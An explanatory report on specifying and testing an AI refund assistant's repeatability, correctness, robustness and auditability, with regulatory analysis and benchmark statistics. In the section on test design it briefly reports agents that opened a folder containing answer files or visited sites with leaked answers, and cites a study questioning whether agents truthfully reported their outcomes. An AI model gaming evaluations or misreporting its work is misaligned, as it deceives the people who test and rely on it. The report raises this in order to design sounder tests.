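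However, the two deterministic runs measure something narrower than the 770 sampled ones. Suppose the edit raises the probability of "approved" from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers "denied" from 0.6 to 0.5. Greedy decoding writes "denied" both times, so the runs show no effect, although the edited fact shifted each probability by ten percentage points. A shift in the probability of "approved" from 0.49 to 0.51 could reverse the decision and look much more important than it is. If the model decides without writing reasoning first, an engineer who can see its probabilities can measure the shift directly from one run of each version.

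A single reversal is also weak evidence that the order date matters, since almost any edit can change an answer. Better evidence would come from a series of runs in which the engineers try order dates from February 25 to March 2 and keep the delivery date at March 3. If the assistant is counting from the order date, it should deny the refund for orders up to February 28, which is 31 days before March 31, and approve it from March 1, which is 30 days before. An accidental effect of the edit would be unlikely to change the answer exactly at the policy's limit.

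Even that result has two possible explanations, because the month changes at the same point. The assistant might be counting days, or the word "February" might be affecting its decision. To tell which, the engineers could move every date forward by a week, so that the kettle arrives on March 10 and the assistant's current date is April 7. If the assistant is counting days, the decision should now change between order dates of March 7 and March 8. The engineers can do all this in a dozen runs on a deterministic system.

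The results would apply only to the wording that the engineers tested. The customer's second message contained the same order date and got an approval, so trying the same series of dates in that message might not change the decision. The experiments would show which changes alter the output, but not how the network uses the date or why the first wording led it to the wrong one. An auditor could report that, for this message and these facts, the decision depended on the order date. To conclude that the assistant "counts from the order date" in general, the auditor would need to test many other messages.

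The effect of changed facts is harder to test with an agent. The engineers must replace the live tools with stored results, or each rerun might send a real refund. But if the new date leads the agent to look up a different order, there is no stored result for that lookup. Somebody then has to supply one, and the comparison depends partly on what they choose.

### Keeping the record and regenerating it

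An original record is evidence of what the system did at the time, while a regenerated one shows what the system does now, under conditions the engineers believe to be the same. If the conditions are the same and the system is deterministic, the two records will match, so a rerun is a useful check on the original.

For example, if someone changes "approved" to "denied" in the log to hide a missing payment, an exact rerun will expose the change. A mismatch would be much less informative on an ordinary hosted service, where the text can vary for harmless reasons. But a careful forger could also change the delivery date in the stored prompt. The rerun would then produce a denial, and the false record would appear correct. To catch that, the auditor would have to check the delivery company's records or compare the log with a copy the shop gave to an outsider at the time.

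Customers can no longer regenerate an output after the provider retires the model, unless they have their own copy. Providers have recently retired versions little more than a year after release. The shop could send the kettle request to the newer model, but an approval would show only what that model does, not whether the old one had denied the request or on what basis.

An auditor therefore needs the original record. With a complete one, an auditor in 2028 could still answer every question in the table except what would have changed the decision. If the shop had kept only the customer's message and planned to regenerate the rest, the auditor could answer almost none of them. For decisions that people are likely to dispute, a company should run the changed-fact tests while the model version is still available and keep the results with the original record.

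Complete records have costs of their own. Prompts contain personal data, so the company has to protect them and eventually delete them.

### Whether bank regulators require identical outputs

The main US and Canadian guidance and the EU's rules do not require identical output. Khatchadourian and Franco made it the test for regulated use in banking, so a buyer could easily conclude that regulators had asked for it. Some of the regulatory texts use words such as "deterministic", "repeatable" or "consistently", but about other things.

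In the United States, the current guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on April 17, 2026, to replace the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The new guidance describes good practice as testing a model before use, comparing its outputs with real-world outcomes, monitoring it as conditions change, and having independent experts challenge it. These practices mainly concern whether a model is right and fit for its purpose.

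The guidance would not be a strong basis for a determinism requirement even if it mentioned one. It excludes AI agents and generative AI, including language models, although it tells banks to apply their own governance to tools it does not cover. It also "does not set forth enforceable standards", but regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

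The guidance's definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The exclusion would cover the shop's old refund form. It doesn't cover a language model at temperature zero, whose answers come from weights that training fitted to data rather than from rules that someone wrote, although a vendor might argue otherwise.

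A later document, *Super Intelligence* (2026), gives language models more attention. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it on November 4 as a framework for its examiners. The document uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements and creates no new expectations for banks. The framework therefore can't require banks to produce identical outputs.

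The framework also treats variation as normal in these systems. According to Morrison Foerster, non-determinism is one factor that may affect how often, how broadly and how independently a bank reviews a system. The bank may also set monitoring thresholds that allow for "expected variability", while watching for rare events that could cause serious harm.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying risk by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it. Under this framework, a predictable system is not necessarily safe. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

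US bank regulators may make their expectations more specific. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative AI and agents. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations.

Canada has gone further in bringing AI under its general rules for models. *Guideline E-23*, from the country's financial regulator, OSFI, includes AI in its definition of a model. It takes effect on May 1, 2027 and covers all federally regulated banks and insurers. It calls for "clear, consistent, and repeatable practices for developing models". This describes how a bank's staff should build and document models, so a bank could comply while using a model that words every answer differently.

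Banks and insurers asked about some of these points during the consultation on OSFI's *Guideline E-23* (2025). In the September 2025 letter that accompanied the guideline, the regulator used "reproducibility" to mean the match between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in service. The letter also tells institutions to set their own criteria for when a self-learning model has materially changed. Because OSFI allows models to keep learning, it can't expect their outputs to stay identical indefinitely.

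OSFI is much more specific about records. For any model with more than negligible risk, an institution should record the version, the date it went into service, the owner, the reviewer, the approver, the data sources, the approved uses and the known limitations. These records would help an auditor establish which version ran and who was responsible, but they describe the model as a whole, so the auditor would still need the log of the individual decision.

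In the guideline, OSFI also expects institutions to keep a retired model and its documentation for a set period, as a benchmark or fallback. This requirement comes closest to supporting reruns, although a retained model need not be deterministic. Keeping a retired model is also difficult for a bank that rents it, because the provider holds the weights. When institutions asked what to do about vendors that won't share enough documentation, OSFI made no exception and left each institution to obtain what it needs. A bank would have to negotiate access to old versions before signing the contract.

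The guideline asks for explainability, but the level can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. A model that drafts marketing emails would need much less explainability than one that decides on loans. Press coverage can make the guideline sound stricter than it is. In July, less than a year before the guideline's start date, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) presented it as a deadline for financial institutions to prove how their AI reaches its decisions.

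### Logging and accuracy under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places most of its detailed duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. It reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the start date for such stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the start date is August 2, 2028, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's system for assessing a person's credit would.

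The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. A system that never gives the same answer twice can meet this requirement, as long as it records the relevant events.

The article doesn't specify most of what the logs must contain. It lists required items only for remote biometric identification systems, which match people's faces or other features against a database. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance document from the company BAUER GROUP, presents that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A bank that used only this list would record when its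 credit model ran but might not record the model version or the complete prompt.

Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for the organization using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs. Knowing how much the output varies would help a bank interpret it, but the article doesn't require the variation to be zero.

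Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently" in those respects throughout their lifetime. This means a consistent standard of performance, though it is easily mistaken for a demand for determinism. A credit system that is right 96% of the time every month could meet the requirement even if it worded its reports differently on each run. Denying the same valid application a hundred times in identical words would not help a system meet it.

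Under Article 26, organizations that use high-risk systems must monitor them, assign people to oversee them and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires. A company that deletes its logs after six months may have no evidence to offer when someone disputes a decision a year later.

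### The right to an explanation

The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, this right applies when an organization uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If a person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization must provide, on request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

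For a rejected loan, that would mean telling the applicant whether the model made a recommendation or the final decision, what part the staff played, and which facts mattered most. The article doesn't require the bank to rerun the model or account for every calculation in the network. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must give people enough insight to challenge the decision effectively. A bank that only forwarded the model's chain of thought might not meet that standard.

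It is unclear when people will be able to use this right. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3. Article 86 is outside those sections, in Chapter IX, but the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed.

Data protection law already provides a related right. In case C-203/22, which the EU Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that a person in this position is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

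Reruns with one fact changed can supply that kind of explanation. With a deterministic system, a lender could raise an applicant's income in steps and tell the applicant the level at which the rejection becomes an approval. A lender with sampled output would need many runs at each step and could only report how the chance of approval changed. The judgment doesn't require identical outputs, but they could make the explanation much simpler.

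In either case, the lender has to test the version it used for the decision. If the provider has retired that version, reruns on its successor would test a procedure that the lender didn't use for this customer.

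## How to specify and test each property separately

Regulators mostly leave companies to decide how accurate and consistent an AI system has to be, so a company that buys one needs its own standard. Nobody can test whether a system is "deterministic and auditable" because the phrase doesn't specify what has to repeat, how often the system may be wrong, or which records an auditor should find. Researchers have begun to measure such properties separately, and a buyer can adapt some of their measures for a contract.

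### Twelve measures of an agent's behavior

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, studied how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems. They divided reliability into four dimensions and wrote twelve metrics to cover them:

- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same results, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money on every run.
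- **Robustness:** it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rewords the request.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and is higher when it is right than when it is wrong.
- **Safety:** it rarely breaks the rules, and does little harm when it does.

The overall score averages the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster. They also left accuracy out of the score because they wanted to measure what accuracy misses, so a buyer who asks only for a high score has not asked for correct answers. None of the metrics covers explainability.

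The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They ran each model on every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They used GPT-4o to reword each task five ways, full of typos and abbreviations. They also made tool calls fail at random, renamed data fields, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished.

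### A consistency score that ignores correctness

For each task *t*, let *p*ₜ be the share of the runs that succeeded. Outcome consistency is the average over all *T* tasks of a simple square:

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that always fails therefore gets the same score as one that always succeeds. If the shop's assistant denied the valid kettle claim on all five runs, that task would score 1.

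On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9% of the questions right but scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, level with the highest scores on the page. Its answers may still have differed between runs, because the formula counts only successes and failures. Five different wrong answers to one question score 1, just as five identical answers would.

An agent that succeeds on half its attempts should score 0, but with only five runs per task it will average 0.2 by chance. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, an early version of the formula gave 0 to every task whose runs didn't all have the same outcome, so figures from the preprint can be much lower than the corrected ones.

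The robustness scores need similar care. Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The table compares three models on τ-bench, using figures from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Prompt robustness |
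|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 1.000 |

A buyer who required scores of at least 0.75 for consistency and 0.95 for prompt robustness would accept Claude 3 Haiku and reject GPT-5.2. Claude 3 Haiku is a small model from 2024 that fails four tasks in five, and GPT-5.2 is almost three times as accurate.

### What changed in 24 months

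Over the 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency also varies by task for a single model. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists its consistency, with steps and costs included, as 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

Rewording still lowered many models' accuracy, especially on GAIA, and the latest models were only modestly better. The size of this effect is uncertain because the only automatic filter on GPT-4o's rewordings removed very short ones. In one printed example, a question about the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became a question about the population of Paris, which saves the agent two steps.

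Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. But on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A shop that planned to send low-confidence refunds to its staff would have to test whether the model's confidence is actually lower on the refunds it gets wrong.

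Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The consistency formula may also explain part of the result, since it gives a weak model a high score on every task the model always fails.

### Whether enough capability would make reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately from accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would always be right and therefore consistent. They accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect. Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, engineers can find those tasks and either fix the failures or pass the tasks to people, which they can't do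 if it fails on different tasks each time.

The objection is stronger than this reply makes it seem. On the dashboard, the six agents with the highest overall reliability are also the six most accurate, and the correlation between the two scores across all 15 agents is about 0.92. For a buyer choosing among these agents, accuracy would have been a good predictor of overall reliability. In newer tests that repeat each task, however, some agents are equally accurate but differ in reliability.

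Those tests usually report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces pass@*k* to 2021 work on code generation and pass^*k* to the original τ-bench paper of 2024.

Suppose two agents each succeed on 60% of single tries. Agent A always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 60% chance on every task. With three tries per task, agent A scores 60% on both pass@3 (at least one try succeeds) and pass^3 (all three succeed). Agent B has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and a pass^3 of 0.6³ = 21.6%. A demonstration that shows the best of three tries would make agent B look far better, although a customer who sends one request has the same average chance of success with either agent.

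Researchers estimate pass^*k* from a larger number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeed, *WRIT* (2026) gives the estimate for a task as

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. With five successes in eight runs, pass^3 is 10/56, or 18%. *Incident-Arena* (2026) instead raises each task's success rate to the power *k*, which for the same eight runs gives (5/8)³, or 24%. Buyers should check which method a vendor used before they compare figures.

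*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) measured current models over eight runs of each task.

| Model | One try | All eight tries | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | 44% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally accurate on one try, but GPT-6 Astra solves more tasks at least once and fewer tasks every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeds much less often than GPT-6 Astra on one try, but it solves more tasks on all eight tries. These differences support measuring each property separately.

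The table also shows that failures cluster in certain tasks. If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of passing each try at every task, it would pass all eight tries on only 5% of tasks (0.69⁸). It does so on 44%, so it must solve some tasks nearly always and others rarely. A business could try to identify the hard tasks and send them to staff.

The drop from one try to several also appears in tests closer to the shop's work. *BizAgentBench* (2026) checks whether an agent followed the required process as well as whether it reached the goal. GPT-6 Sol's score there fell from 61.3% on one try to 40.0% on three. The best system in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% but succeeded in all three rounds on 78.2% of the 555 tasks. Customer support was the hardest area there, with an average success rate of 56% across 16 models.

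The other objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool is not much use if it returns the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle that would stop an agent that always takes the same route. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

The choice between pass@*k* and pass^*k* depends on whether someone can check several attempts and pick a correct one. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which ran each programming task five times, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once (pass@*k*) and 9 every time (pass^*k*), while GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. A programmer who can run and check several attempts would do better with Claude Opus 5.5. A shop can send a customer only one refund decision, so it should care more about pass^*k*.

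### The refund requirement, rewritten

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues think that nobody can yet define failure or the operating conditions for AI agents in general, because an agent may encounter almost any website, tool or instruction. But a shop can define both for a narrow product such as the refund assistant. A failure is a decision that departs from the policy, a payment made before the date check, or a second payment for the same order. The operating conditions are written messages in English from logged-in customers about orders in the shop's database.

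With those settled, the shop can replace "deterministic and auditable" with four clauses. The pass marks here are invented, and a real shop would set them based on the consequences of an error.

| Property | Clause |
|---|---|
| Repeatability | The shop runs 300 test requests five times each, with the live settings and the same stored data. At least 98% of the requests get the same decision on all five runs. Every run that pays checks the delivery date first and pays only once. |
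| Correctness | On the first run of those 300 requests, the assistant makes no wrong decision. Two employees have worked out the right decisions separately from the policy and the order records. |
| Robustness to wording | Employees write five rewordings of each request without changing the facts. For at least 95% of the requests, the assistant decides all six versions correctly. |
| Auditability | For 300 decisions from the live service, the record holds the complete prompt, the policy and model versions, the settings, every tool call with its input and result, and the decision. Nothing is missing. |

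The repeatability clause compares decisions across runs instead of counting successes, so five different wrong outcomes would fail it. It doesn't require identical wording or a fixed order for harmless lookups, because the replay studies found many such differences in agents that reached the same decision. It also doesn't mention temperature, so a vendor may meet it with greedy decoding, a majority vote or fixed rules in code, and a shop can apply it to a model that has no temperature setting. If the engineers want exact reruns to find faults, they should ask for them in a separate clause that names the model version, the server software and the hardware.

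Measured correctness depends on the labels as well as the assistant. An outside group had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The models' accuracy rose considerably on this cleaner set because some of the "failures" had been mistakes in the tasks or the answer key. The two employees should therefore work separately, and a third should settle any disagreement.

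The assistant and its vendor must also have no access to the answers. The Princeton group found that its GAIA agents could open a folder containing the answer file, and that some had gone to websites with copies of the answers. The group has since blocked both. A shop can keep its test requests private and use new ones for each round.

For wording, the clause sets a minimum accuracy, because a ratio like prompt robustness would let a poor assistant pass by being equally poor on every version. The requirement to get all six versions right resembles the strict score in *Same Question, Different Answers*. Five rewordings won't expose every weakness, as *The Wording Effect* found, so the shop should also test real customers' messages, including those with typos.

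A log doesn't show what it omits, so the shop should draw some of the 300 from the payment provider's list of refunds and some from customers' complaints, then look for each one in the log. Complete records can also expose a problem. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reexamined 84 runs that a benchmark had scored as passes. Only 19 survived four checks: whether the grader's own logic confirmed the pass, whether the agent had done the work, whether it reported the outcome truthfully and whether the result held over five runs.

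The clauses do not include a promise to reveal the network's reasons, because the shop could not test it. The shop can add a changed-fact test on 100 of the requests as a fifth clause. Changing only the order date should never change the decision, while moving the delivery date across the 30-day limit should always change it unless another rule applies.

Pan and colleagues would have the shop retest the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, policy, workflow or a tool changes, because earlier results may no longer hold. Rabanser and colleagues would also set stricter pass marks for an assistant that acts more independently. The shop can accept more errors if an employee reads every denial before it goes out than if the assistant's decision is final.

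### How many cases a test needs

The calculation for confirming a repair with repeated runs also works for a set of different requests. If the shop tests 300 independent requests and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

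The table gives the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence.

| Cases tested | No errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Assistants well within the 1% limit will often fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 300 requests without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about one time in four. The shop could instead allow two errors in 628 requests, which supports the same 1% limit and raises the 0.5% assistant's chance of passing from 22% to 39%, but requires labeling more than twice as many requests.

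The 300 requests must be separate cases. If the assistant is deterministic, running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 runs, but the last nine runs of each request add no information. With no errors in 30 cases, an error rate of up to 9.5% is still plausible. Repeats are a little more informative when the output is sampled, but attempts at the same task still share its difficulty, as *sudo L7* (2026) points out about its own results. For the same reason, wording each of the 300 requests six ways gives 1,800 messages but only 300 cases.

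That test of coding agents also shows that a small set of tasks can distinguish two products only when their scores are far apart. It has 60 tasks with three attempts at each. Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate was 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, and the benchmark's report treats the gap as noise. Claude Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 by 20 points, more than a conservative margin of error of 17.3 points.

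A low overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate on rare requests. If one request in 100 concerns damaged goods, a random sample of 300 will include about three. Three right answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 63% on damaged goods. If a rare kind of request matters, the shop has to collect extra examples of it and report the result separately.

### Fixed rules in code, interpretation in the model

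The shop can make all these tests easier to pass by leaving the model less to decide. The 30-day limit is a fixed rule, so ordinary code can apply it. The model reads the customer's message and fills in a short form with the order number, the item and the reason for the return. The code then looks up the delivery date and applies the limit.

Like the shop's old software, the date check then always makes the same decision for the same completed form and order record, and an auditor can read the rule. The customer's phrasing can affect the decision only through the form. A script can try every number of days from 0 to 365 in less than a second, so the shop doesn't need random samples to test the rule. The rule can still be wrong if nobody updated the code after a policy change.

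Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype built this way. It was meant to turn the logs of industrial work shifts into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. At first, the model wrote the whole summary from a single prompt containing the log. Every output was in the right file format, but none had real content in every required section.

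The team then listed every field of the summary in a spreadsheet and checked whether the log already contained its value. It did for more than half of the fields, including times, entry numbers, severity ratings and operators' descriptions. Code now copies these values from the log. The model only handles fields that need interpretation, such as an event's classification or whether a problem was still active, and it gives the relevant log entry number with each answer. If the model returns a different severity from the operator's, the code keeps the operator's value and records the attempted change.

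This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. In the summaries that still failed, the operators had logged no system conditions, and the code had left sections empty. The team changed the code to record what it had checked and state that it had found nothing, so that readers could tell a quiet shift from a software fault. Completeness then rose to 73% and finally to 100%, and stayed there when the team switched to another model.

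The results come from 15 synthetic logs. These were not all fresh cases, because the team used its test results to find the faults it fixed. Even if they had been, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 18% after a perfect score. The 100% score also measures only whether the sections are present. Microsoft reports that the copied fields match the log in every test but gives no figure for how often the model's classifications are right. The model links each conclusion to its sources last, after the summary is finished, and Microsoft describes this step as the least validated.

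In the shop's system, most of the remaining risk is in how the model fills in the form. Suppose a customer writes, "The kettle I ordered on February 27 came on March 3," and the model enters February 27 as the delivery date. The code then counts 32 days and denies a valid refund. The calculation is exact and repeatable, and the stated reason, that more than 30 days have passed since the date on the form, accurately describes what the code did.

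The best protection against that mistake is to take any date the shop already has from its records, not from the model. The model can still choose the wrong order, for example if the customer has bought two kettles. Both orders would pass a check that the order belongs to the customer, so the assistant should ask, "Do you mean the kettle delivered on March 3?" The model can also record "arrived broken" as a change of mind, and then the code never applies the rule for damaged goods.

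Errors also compound across the form. If three boxes are each correct 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are correct on only 94% of requests. The shop should test each box against labeled messages and store the completed form with the original message. When a customer complains, an auditor can then see whether the model misread the message or the code applied the wrong rule.

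The split protects the shop only if the agent can't bypass the code. An agent with its own access to the payment system could send a refund that the rule forbids, so the payment system should accept requests only from the code. Rabanser and colleagues list such checks, which they call verified wrappers, among the open research questions. It can be difficult to decide what should happen when the wrapper rejects the agent's output. For a refund, the shop can pass the case to an employee.

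Some policies also can't be written as a check in code. If the shop promises to replace goods that fail "within a reasonable time", code has no number to compare against. The model or an employee has to judge what is reasonable for a kettle, and the shop needs labeled cases to test that judgment.
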